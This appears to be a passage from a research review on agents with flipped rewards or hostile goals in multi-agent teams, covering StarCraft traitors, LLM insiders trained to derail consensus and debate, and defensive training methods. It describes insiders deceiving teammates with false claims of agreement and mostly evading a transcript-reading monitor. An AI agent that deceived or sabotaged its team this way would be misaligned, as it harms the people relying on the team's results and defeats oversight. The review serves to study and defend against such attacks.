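The left side is the return after flipping every agent's reward, and the right side is the return after flipping one agent's reward while its teammates are frozen. By the minimax argument used for the two-player games, learning teammates could guarantee at least as much return as frozen ones. Flipping the whole team's reward therefore gives an upper limit on the harm one flipped agent can do, but the actual harm may be much smaller.

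For the two robots carrying a beam, the payoff is 10 when they cooperate, −40 when one robot's reward is flipped, and −140 when both rewards are flipped. In the last case, one robot moves at speed 0 and the other at speed 10. Neither robot could cause that result alone, because both must work together to pull as far apart as possible.

The StarCraft results follow the same order when measured by team reward. Teams with one traitor kept a reward of roughly 10 to 12 and killed between 1.3 and 6.3 enemies, while teams in which every agent trained on flipped rewards earned 0 to 5.9 and killed almost none. Win rates don't show this difference because they are at or near zero in both cases. The comparison is only approximate because one attack acted on learning agents and the other on frozen ones, and because the traitor's reward included the deaths of its allies.

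A team trained on flipped rewards fails by avoiding combat, while the traitor's loyal teammates keep fighting and lose. An engineer could repair the traitor's team by replacing the traitor, but would have to retrain every agent in the other team.

### Whether learning protects the team

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Model and Method*, argue that attacks on deployed teams may exaggerate the danger because the learners had no chance to anticipate the attacker. They propose attacking during training instead, when the learners can observe the corrupted experience and adapt to it.

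Their attack changes how agents sample actions but leaves the rewards alone. It keeps the changes small enough that the other agents can't distinguish them from ordinary exploration. The attack still did significant damage by upsetting the balance between trying new actions and using ones that already worked, so a chance to adapt is not enough to protect a team.

Their criticism does apply to the experiments with frozen teammates. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's tests, teammates that resumed learning recovered most of their losses, and retraining undid part of the damage in the minority-influence study.

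Those teammates could recover because their own rewards were still correct. But when an attacker alters the reward that the whole team shares, learning makes the damage worse. In the MARLSafe test, the true team reward kept falling during training as the agents got better at earning the altered one.

### From training to deployment

Flipping an agent's reward at test time can't reproduce the MARLSafe result if the deployed policies are frozen and don't take past rewards as input, because the damage in MARLSafe happened while the agents were learning their policies.

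The result is more relevant to a team that keeps learning from one central reward after deployment. Such a team would start with policies that already work, whereas the MARLSafe teams learned under attack. Experience from before the attack might slow the decline, particularly if the algorithm keeps training on stored episodes, but the reward test didn't cover this case.

Flipping the whole team's reward can also require less tampering over time, because there is nothing to flip once the team earns zero reward. Two of the four MARLSafe teams reached that point. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues design their attack on a single learner to have the same property. Their analysis applies better to a team with one central reward than to a flip of one agent's reward, because such a team can be treated as a single learner that chooses every agent's actions.

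An attacker who flips only one agent's copy of the team reward may have to keep falsifying it. If the teammates go on hurting enemies, the team reward stays positive, and the attacker has to falsify the altered agent's copy each time they succeed. The attacker can stop only if the altered agent prevents its teammates from scoring at all, which even the StarCraft traitors, facing frozen teammates, didn't manage.

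## Language-model teams with one member working against the group

Teams of language models usually run with fixed weights, so they resemble the frozen StarCraft teams more than the teams that keep learning. But their members read each other's messages, which changes what they do next. In two 2026 studies, an agent trained to make its group fail lowered agreement among the loyal members, and in a debate it cut their accuracy from 69% to 25%. Neither study reversed the reward of an agent that had been cooperating, because the hostile agent, or insider, already had its goal when it joined the group.

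### Adapting to a conversation

A language-model agent draws each message and decision from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)$, where $\theta$ is its weights and $h$ is its context, the text it is given, including its instructions and the conversation so far. Learning from reward changes $\theta$, which affects every later conversation, while adapting to a conversation changes only $h$. So if an operator removes the insider and starts a new conversation, its teammates behave as they did before, unless they saved something from the old conversation in persistent memory.

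Like any frozen policy, a deployed agent is unaffected by a reversed reward unless the reward enters its context. Some developers put an agent's past attempts and scores in its context so that it can improve. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether those scores matter by reversing them within their original range, as Yu and colleagues did with a StarCraft agent's reward. An agent working alone on coding problems and simulated science experiments improved almost as much with reversed scores as with true ones. Using random scores or no scores also made little difference. In another test, six models saw a fixed set of past attempts at coding problems. The attempts and their true scores helped in 147 of 360 cases, but the true scores beat both reversed and random ones in only 14. The models mostly imitated the attempts they saw, and seeing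 a bad attempt made them more likely to repeat it.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about scores. With its past attempts and their scores in context, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of a set of arithmetic puzzles within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and kept the best. It did worse without the scores. But they did not try reversed scores, and one of their main comparisons changed the instructions as well as removing the scores. False rewards can mislead the small transformers that Sasnauskas and colleagues studied, but those models were trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. For a general-purpose model, a reversed score looks like an unreliable way to turn an agent against its team. A hostile prompt or hostile training is more direct, and the insider studies used both.

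### An insider in a consensus game

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places four agents on a line of positions from 0 to 20. In each round, every agent sees the others' positions and latest messages, then sends a short message and picks its next position. Three loyal agents, all running on GPT-4o, have ten rounds to gather at one position. The fourth agent, the insider, earns a reward for every round in which the loyal agents still disagree, which nearly reverses the team's goal.

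The insider trained in a simulation of how the loyal agents react. It chose a position, and a fixed template supplied the words. The loyal agents agreed in 95% of games when an extra cooperative agent replaced the insider, 86% when the insider was a language model prompted to prevent agreement, and 83% when it was the trained one.

Most of the damage therefore came from having a hostile member at all. Each figure covers 500 games, split evenly among ten mixes of stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents. The three-point gap between the two insiders is small enough to be chance. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the group reached agreement more often when the trained insider was present (96%) than when it was absent (82%), but this may also be chance.

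*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the same game. The loyal agents ran on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the insider learned to write its own messages. The insider earned a positive reward if the loyal agents failed to agree by the end and a negative one if they succeeded. It also earned smaller rewards during the game for increasing their disagreement. Since the game has only two outcomes, the final reward is a reversed team reward, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The table gives averages over 1,000 games.

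| Fourth agent | Games in which the loyal agents agreed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 45.8% |
| Language model with a prompt to prevent agreement | 32.4% |
| Random positions | 30.4% |
| Always the end of the line farthest from the group's average | 24.4% |
| Trained to choose positions only | 23.2% |
| Trained to choose positions and messages | 14.0% |

Random positions caused almost half the drop that the fully trained insider did, and the rule of going to the far end caused two-thirds of it. In StarCraft, random actions caused an even larger share of the trained insider's damage. In the language-model team, training clearly added to the damage only when it covered the messages. An insider that learned only positions caused a barely larger drop than the far-end rule.

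Giving the group more time or more loyal agents didn't solve the problem. In groups of four to eight loyal agents, 62 to 66% of attacked games had still not ended in agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 36 to 48% when the extra member was cooperative. Adding loyal agents provides no redundancy in this game because every one of them has to agree.

The damage also depended on which agents the insider could reach. Ju and colleagues arranged five loyal agents and the insider in several networks. When the loyal agents could communicate only through the insider, agreement fell from 24% to 2%. When the insider could reach only a stubborn agent at the centre of the network, agreement rose slightly, from 80% to 88%. The damage varied by model as well. The same insider cut agreement from 96% to 21% among agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, but had little more effect than random positions among Gemma-3-12B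 agents.

### An insider in a debate

In Ju and colleagues' other task, three loyal agents and an insider debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds, reading each other's short arguments and revising their answers. The loyal agents then decided the team's answer by majority vote. The insider always argued for one particular wrong answer. It earned 1 if the loyal majority chose that answer, −1 if the majority was right, and 0 otherwise. This reward reverses the team's reward and adds a bonus when the majority chooses the insider's answer.

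Across 400 questions, each debated three times, the loyal agents' accuracy was 68.9% without an attack. It fell to 61.0% when an untrained model argued for the wrong answer, and to 31.9% when the trained insider did. When the trained insider also used a simulation of its teammates to choose among several drafts, accuracy fell to 25.4%.

This separates the effect of a hostile member from the effect of losing a helpful one better than the StarCraft experiments do. Only the loyal agents' answers count, so the insider's own wrong answer can't lower the score. The untrained insider also gave the group no honest help, which suggests that losing a helpful member explains at most about 8 of the 43.5 points lost and that the rest came from what the trained insider wrote.

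On one question, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. A loyal agent correctly answered 10. The insider then said that the sum was 12 and that the group had agreed on it, and the loyal agent switched to 12, although its weights were the same in both rounds.

The experimenters had told one of the three loyal agents to be extremely suggestible, which made the group easier to mislead. But that agent alone can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Even if it had gone from always right to always wrong, the group's average would have fallen only to 35.6%, so the two neutral agents must also have changed their answers.

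A language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13% of the debates, and it accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. Rules that hid suspicious messages from the loyal agents raised their accuracy under attack to between 32% and 46%. Retraining the loyal agents to keep the answers they would have given without an insider raised their accuracy to 68.8%, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against the new agents.

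### Harm through a shared resource

A hostile member can also hurt its teammates without persuading them of anything. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a fishing simulation in which four language-model agents discuss how much to catch and then fish from a common stock. Groups of cooperative GPT-4.1-mini agents kept the stock alive for all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative member, the stock lasted 5.2 rounds on average, and the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 48. The stock collapsed fastest when that member took more than its fair share or moved early to set the terms for the others.

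Kulshreshtha and colleagues changed only the agent's instructions, giving it a detailed plan that was updated after every round. Most of these plans made the agent selfish. Reversing its reward could have had the opposite effect, as it did in the foraging game, and led the agent to leave the fish to the others. Some models failed even without a saboteur. Groups of cooperative Mistral-7B agents, for example, exhausted the fish stock in the first round.

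### One defection, then one concession

These experiments don't show what happens after a hostile member stops working against the group. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests this on a small scale with two Gemini Pro agents in a Cournot market, the kind used in the proof about ten firms. Each agent produces a quantity $x$ and earns $x(15 - X)$, where $X$ is the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25, but if both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents started at 5 and gradually reduced production to 3.75 by round 5.

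In round 6, the experimenters made one agent produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the experimenters made the first agent concede by producing only 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75. The experimenters changed only the first agent's moves, not the agents' rewards or weights.

The retaliation may have been self-interest, since an agent facing an output of 5.625 earns 21.9 by producing 5 and 21.1 by staying at 3.75. Self-interest doesn't explain the return to cooperation as well, because an agent facing an output of 2.5 earns 32.8 by producing 3.75 but could earn 39.1 by producing 6.25.

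This is encouraging but limited evidence that cooperation can recover. Yao, Chen and Zhang illustrate one sequence and don't report how often they repeated it. In their sample prompt for a different game, they tell agents to match cooperative moves and punish exploitation, so similar instructions may have produced the pattern here. Cooperation also weakened without interference near the end of the game, when one agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9. Most importantly, cooperation recovered after the experimenters supplied a concession. An agent with a lasting hostile goal would have no reason to make one to restore cooperation.

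Even agents with no hostile goal may rarely return to cooperation after mutual defection. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) put the chance at 9% for neutral agents that couldn't talk and 22% for those that could. Messages let an agent explain that a defection was an accident, but an insider in a debate uses them to mislead. Cutting off communication would therefore protect the group from persuasion but make honest mistakes harder to repair.

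### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these experiments took place in simulations or laboratories, including the few that used physical robots or robot hardware. A search for real incidents found no case of someone altering one agent's reward in a deployed team. The search covered only traffic control, not trading, communication networks, robot fleets or incident databases, so it can't rule out such cases. The chatbot Tay learned from corrupted feedback in public use, but it had no teammates.

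In traffic control, the opportunity for a real attack may not have arisen yet. CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* describes an attack study on four simulated intersections in Minnesota. Raphael Stern, the engineer who led the study, expects signal controllers that learn from rewards to reach real streets in the future. In wireless networks, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* considers a hypothetical attacker who knows both the environment and the learning algorithm.

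Such an attack could easily go unnoticed in ordinary logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, and keeping the records longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. But these records would not include a reward used only for training. They would show that an agent had started to behave differently, but a software fault or a broken sensor could also explain that change.

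To identify an altered reward, investigators would need timestamped records of both the reward the environment produced and the reward the learner received. They would also need copies of the agent's policy from before and after the change. Running both copies on the same recorded situations would show whether the agent's behaviour had changed or only its circumstances. For a language-model agent, the equivalent records are its full context, model version and any training rewards.

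Tracing the effect on teammates also requires their records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining the logs of several agents to model how a malfunction spreads through a network. Copies of the teammates' policies would also show whether they had learned from what they observed or read, or only reacted to it.

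## Tests of training methods meant to withstand a reversed teammate

The StarCraft teams that lost to a traitor had never trained with one. The usual remedy is to put a hostile agent in the team during training, so that the others learn policies that still work when a teammate acts against them. In one StarCraft battle, a method of this kind raised the win rate from 0 to 72% when one agent in the team minimised the team reward. But the hostile agents in these tests either opposed the team from the first step of an episode or malfunctioned for single steps. None started as a cooperator and then learned from a reversed reward.

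### Preparing for the worst teammate

The standard method looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that does best against the most harmful teammate:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\min_{\pi_i^\dagger}\, U(\pi_i^\dagger, \pi_{-i})\Big].$$

Here $U$ is the true team return and $i$ is the agent that turns hostile, drawn at random, with some chance that no agent does. The inner minimum is what an attacker computes when it retrains one agent against frozen teammates, and the outer maximum selects the teammates that do best against that attack.

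The button game shows a possible drawback of this protection. Suppose two players repeat the game for ten rounds, and both normally press left. The table gives player 2's average total for three policies, assuming that a reversed partner does as much harm as it can.

| Player 2's policy | Loyal partner | Reversed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 |
| Random every round | 5 | 5 |
| Left until the first mismatch, then random | 10 | 4.5 |

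Random play gives the best guarantee against a reversed partner, but it loses half the reward when the partner is loyal. It gets a higher average reward than always pressing left only if the partner is more likely to be reversed than loyal. The last policy avoids most of this loss because it waits for evidence.

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues build the same idea into a training method called EIR-MAPPO. Each agent uses its history of observations and actions, $H$, to estimate which teammate is hostile, if any, and then maximises the expected worst case under that estimate. In the formula, the average over $i$ becomes an average given $H$. They prove that, as an episode goes on, such a policy eventually does at least as well against the worst adversary as one that ignores the evidence. The proof assumes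 that no agent switches between cooperative and hostile during an episode.

### One round of training

RADAR, an earlier method, shows how the training works in practice. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, give every agent two policies, one loyal and one hostile. Training runs for 4,000 phases, each of which goes as follows:

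1. The algorithm draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, which sets the share of hostile agents for the phase. With four agents and a draw of 0.3, it rounds up to two.
2. For each of ten episodes, it picks that many agents at random to use their hostile policies. The others use their loyal ones.
3. The agents play. Loyal agents receive the team reward $r$ and hostile agents receive $-r$.
4. In odd-numbered phases the loyal policies learn from these episodes while the hostile policies stay fixed. In even-numbered phases the hostile policies learn instead.

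The number of hostile agents varies, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance. As written, though, the rounding rule leaves almost no training episodes without a hostile agent.

Phan and colleagues tested RADAR on predators chasing prey across a grid, with four or eight agents, and on a simulated factory where four or sixteen agents move between machines. RADAR had the best worst-case performance in three of the four settings, and ordinary cooperative methods matched it in the fourth, the smaller predator game. When half the team consisted of unfamiliar but cooperative agents, RADAR did slightly worse than the ordinary methods in three settings and better in the larger factory. Having more agents wasn't enough to protect the ordinary teams, whose worst-case performance was much poorer with sixteen factory agents than with four.

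"Worst case" here means the worst result against a prepared set of opponents. Phan and colleagues trained those opponents before they trained the teams under test, so no opponent had learned to exploit the team it faced. The opponents were also hostile throughout each episode.

### The case against a single worst-case adversary

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) argues that training against one worst-case adversary tends to reduce performance when everyone cooperates. Such training also prepares the team poorly for agents with other aims or for simple faults. Gradient learning can get stuck, so the adversary that training finds may not be the worst one. In that case, the team has learned to handle little besides that one opponent.

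Their own method, BATPAL, trains the team against several adversaries of different severity. Severity measures how much of the possible damage an adversary $\rho$ does to a reference team, which has had only ordinary cooperative training:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\rho)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the reference team's return when every agent is loyal, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return one hostile agent can force on it, and $V(\rho)$ is its return with adversary $\rho$ in the team. In the StarCraft battle 2s3z, Kazari and Dán use $V_{\max} = 15.3$ and $V_{\min} = 4$. If this range is split into four equal bands, adversaries in the mildest band leave the team a return of at least 12.5, and those in the harshest band leave it less than 6.8.

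Each adversary learns to harm the team being trained as much as it can while staying in its band against the reference team, so it must train against both teams. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to predict from an agent's observations which teammate is hostile and how hostile it is, and the loyal agents' policies take that prediction as an input.

The table compares BATPAL with ordinary training and with EIR-MAPPO. Kazari and Dán separately trained the hostile agent to minimise the team reward. Foraging and landmark scores are rewards rescaled to about 0 to 1, and StarCraft scores are win rates. The last column shows scores for a team that knew which adversary it faced and had trained against it.

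| Task | Teammates | Ordinary | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Adversary known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | all loyal | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | one hostile | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents | all loyal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | one hostile | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft 2s3z, 5 agents | all loyal | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| | one hostile | 0% | 35% | 72% | 75% |
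| StarCraft MMM, 10 agents | all loyal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| | one hostile | 46% | 75% | 89% | 87% |

The criticism about lost cooperation holds in foraging but hardly at all in these StarCraft battles. EIR-MAPPO and two other worst-case methods scored between 0.59 and 0.79 in foraging when every agent was loyal. The rescaling exaggerates the gap, since 0.59 and 0.97 correspond to raw rewards of roughly 0.60 and 0.73, but the loss is real. One possible reason is that an agent in foraging often has to wait beside an item for help. As in the stag hunt, waiting makes sense only with a loyal partner, whereas soldiers in StarCraft should keep shooting whether or not a teammate is hostile.

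BATPAL's gains against the hostile agent are large, but they don't show how it would do against a flipped agent trained against BATPAL's own team. In 2s3z, BATPAL won 72% of battles against the hostile agent, which was trained to minimise team reward, but only 38% against an adversary trained against EIR-MAPPO. In the landmark task, where the score is the team reward, BATPAL scored 0.81 against the hostile agent and 0.64 against the one trained against EIR-MAPPO. The hostile agent therefore can't have been a best response to BATPAL.

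The result also depends on the number of bands. With three bands instead of four, BATPAL's win rate against the same agent in 2s3z fell from 72% to 16%, below EIR-MAPPO's. The number of bands mattered much less in the landmark task and in MMM. In another battle, 11m, BATPAL won 29% against the adversary trained on EIR-MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO won 51%. When three of the ten agents in MMM minimised the team reward, no method won.

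BATPAL relies heavily on its guesses about teammates. Without them, it won only 33% of games in 2s3z against the agent minimising team reward. Giving the policy the true label during training was no better, at 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the label gives an adversary's severity but not its behaviour, so it helps little against an adversary the team hasn't met.

*Learning to Contest* suggests that training against varied opponents may not always be necessary. Training against one learning free-rider worked about as well as training against four, or against a league of opponents. Larger groups of free-riders were also easier to handle than a single one, because they left less cooperative surplus to take. But free-riders all have the same goal, so there may be little variety to prepare for, whereas a hostile agent can damage a team in many ways.

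*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversaries trained only to lower the team's value can miss failures of coordination. Its attacker splits the team into two groups, hides the observations that tell one group the most about the other, and changes actions so that the groups stop responding to each other. Teams trained this way also coped better when some agents were missing. This is a useful test because much of the damage in earlier experiments came from merely losing a reliable teammate. However, the attacker never changes an agent's reward.

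### Teammates that turn partway through

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL both assume that a teammate is loyal or hostile for a whole episode. This is realistic if an attacker retrains an agent offline and puts it back between episodes. It is less realistic if an agent turns hostile during an episode, because its earlier good behaviour then counts as evidence that it is loyal.

In the button game, one mismatch was enough to expose the partner. Suppose instead that the evidence is weaker, with a loyal agent twice as likely as a hostile one to take a helpful-looking action and half as likely to take a harmful-looking one. After 20 helpful-looking actions, the odds that the agent is loyal have grown by a factor of about a million. If it then turns hostile, its teammates must see 20 harmful-looking actions before they are as suspicious as they were at the start. A model that allowed for a change at any step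 would react faster. The trained networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but they never encounter a teammate that turns hostile during training.

*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a mid-episode change. Its method, MARTA, adds a learner called the Switcher, which decides at each step whether to make an agent malfunction and which one. The malfunctioning agent acts at random or takes actions that its network rates as bad for the team. The Switcher's reward is the negative of the team reward, minus a penalty $c$ for each malfunction, which should lead it to cause malfunctions when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at junctions and entry points.

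Mguni and colleagues introduced the cost $c$ because an adversary that acts at every step can make a team too cautious. But in most of the experiments in this first version, they set $c$ to zero. They say this restores the ordinary worst-case problem, in which the Switcher has no reason to limit its interventions.

A later version of *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* reports that adding MARTA to QMIX raised final returns under malfunctions by 11% in the traffic game, 21% in a pursuit game and 45% in foraging. In StarCraft the gain was 115% with three marines and 9% with eight, which would be expected if one member's mistakes hurt a larger team less. MARTA did about as well as EIR-MAPPO's approach when the same agent was always faulty, and better in all four environments when any agent could fail at any step.

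These teams therefore coped with sudden, unpredictable malfunctions. But the test draws new malfunctions at each step, so most are isolated bad moves. An agent with a reversed reward would keep working against the team and could learn from its teammates' responses.

### Saboteurs that block learning

Training with a reversed teammate can also fail completely. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer and colleagues explain why with their self-sabotage game, which adds an action to the button game that always leaves the partner with −1. A reversed adversary always takes this action, so the partner gets −1 whatever its policy and has nothing to learn.

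Their remedy is to allow only adversaries that would be sensible partners for somebody:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} U(\pi_{\text{victim}}, \pi_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{\text{adv}} \in BR(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

The destructive action is never a best response under the original rewards, so this rule excludes it. The worst the adversary can now do is press the button its partner isn't pressing, which would be sensible with a partner who favoured that button. The partner learns to mix the two buttons and secures an expected reward of 1/2.

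To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary's only objective is to do well with the manipulator, while the manipulator changes its behaviour so that whatever the adversary learns from it will work badly with the victim. They discard the manipulator after training.

The new method exposes weaknesses in trained agents. In a simulated kitchen, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with an adversary whose main unusual behaviour was walking anticlockwise around the room. In a coin-collecting game where matching colours earn up to 1, an agent trained only with itself scored 0.16 against one such adversary, while an agent trained with a version of the new method scored 0.84. Ordinary training against a partner with a reversed reward ended with a reward of zero.

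But none of this protects against an actual saboteur. All seven kinds of trained agent in the coin game scored zero against a plain reversed adversary, which refused to collect coins. Refusing is the right choice under a flipped agent's new reward, but the rule removes this behaviour from training because it is irrational under the old one. The method prepares agents for unfamiliar partners, and Lauffer and colleagues didn't test a partner that changed after deployment.

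RADAR and BATPAL teams did learn from reversed teammates, which suggests that sabotage blocks learning mainly when the loyal agents can't earn anything without the saboteur. Phan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained RADAR with only one loyal agent. That version improved fastest at first, then got worse as the hostile agents learned to stall it in the factory. With several loyal agents, there is usually still some reward to earn and learn from. In a two-agent task that needs both agents, no training method can make up for a partner that refuses to cooperate.

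### Defending the reward signal

If an outsider is rewriting an agent's reward, another option is to keep that agent from turning hostile. Slower learning rates and resilient consensus limit how far a false reward can shift what agents learn. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead has the agent choose a policy that does well under every true reward the attacker could have altered to produce the false one.

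The attacker is assumed to make the smallest change that puts a target policy ahead of every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$, so it stops as soon as it reaches that margin. Any alternative that trails by exactly $\epsilon$ is therefore suspicious, because it may have been much better before the attack.

Suppose an agent has two actions with true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the attacker wants it to choose B by a margin of 0.2. The smallest change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, lowers A to 0.4 and raises B to 0.6. An agent that knows the margin can infer that the true rewards are $0.4 + \alpha$ for A and $0.6 - \alpha$ for B, for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. If it chooses A with probability $q$, it earns

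$$0.6 - 0.2q + \alpha(2q - 1).$$

For $q$ below 1/2, a large enough $\alpha$ makes this arbitrarily bad. The worst case is least bad at $q = 1/2$, which earns 0.5 under the true rewards, halfway between what the attacker's policy and the best policy earn.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the defended policy's true score is never below its score under the false rewards. In a four-state example, the defended policy scored 0.03, the best policy 0.34, and the attacker's policy apparently −0.42 (the paper seems to have swapped the true and false scores for the attacker's policy). The agent needs a good upper limit on $\epsilon$. If the limit is too low, the agent treats the false reward as the true one, and if it is too high, the agent may avoid the best policy even when nobody has attacked.

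A flip doesn't fit the kind of attacker the method is designed for. In the example, a flip would change A's reward from 1 to −1 and leave B's at 0. This is a bigger change than the attacker needs, so the true rewards fall outside the set the agent considers and the guarantee doesn't apply. An agent that knew its reward had been flipped could flip it back, so the hard part is detecting the flip. The tests also involved a single agent whose rewards were false before it started learning, and the calculation doesn't account for teammates that are learning too.

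Simpler checks examine the size or source of rewards. A range check catches some flips but misses others, including the shifted flip that Yu and colleagues used. Banihashem and colleagues mention outlier removal and trusted data as defences from supervised learning, but note that poisoning can still defeat such methods. Outlier removal looks particularly unsuitable here because a flip leaves the size of each reward unchanged, and rare large rewards may be genuine, such as the bonus for winning.

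Checking the source could be much easier with a team reward, because every agent should receive the same number. Comparing the agents' copies would expose a flip at the first nonzero reward, and with three or more agents, the copy that differs from the others would be the false one. None of the experiments above includes this check. It wouldn't work when agents have individual rewards, and it wouldn't protect against a malicious participant, which can report the correct reward and learn from a different one.
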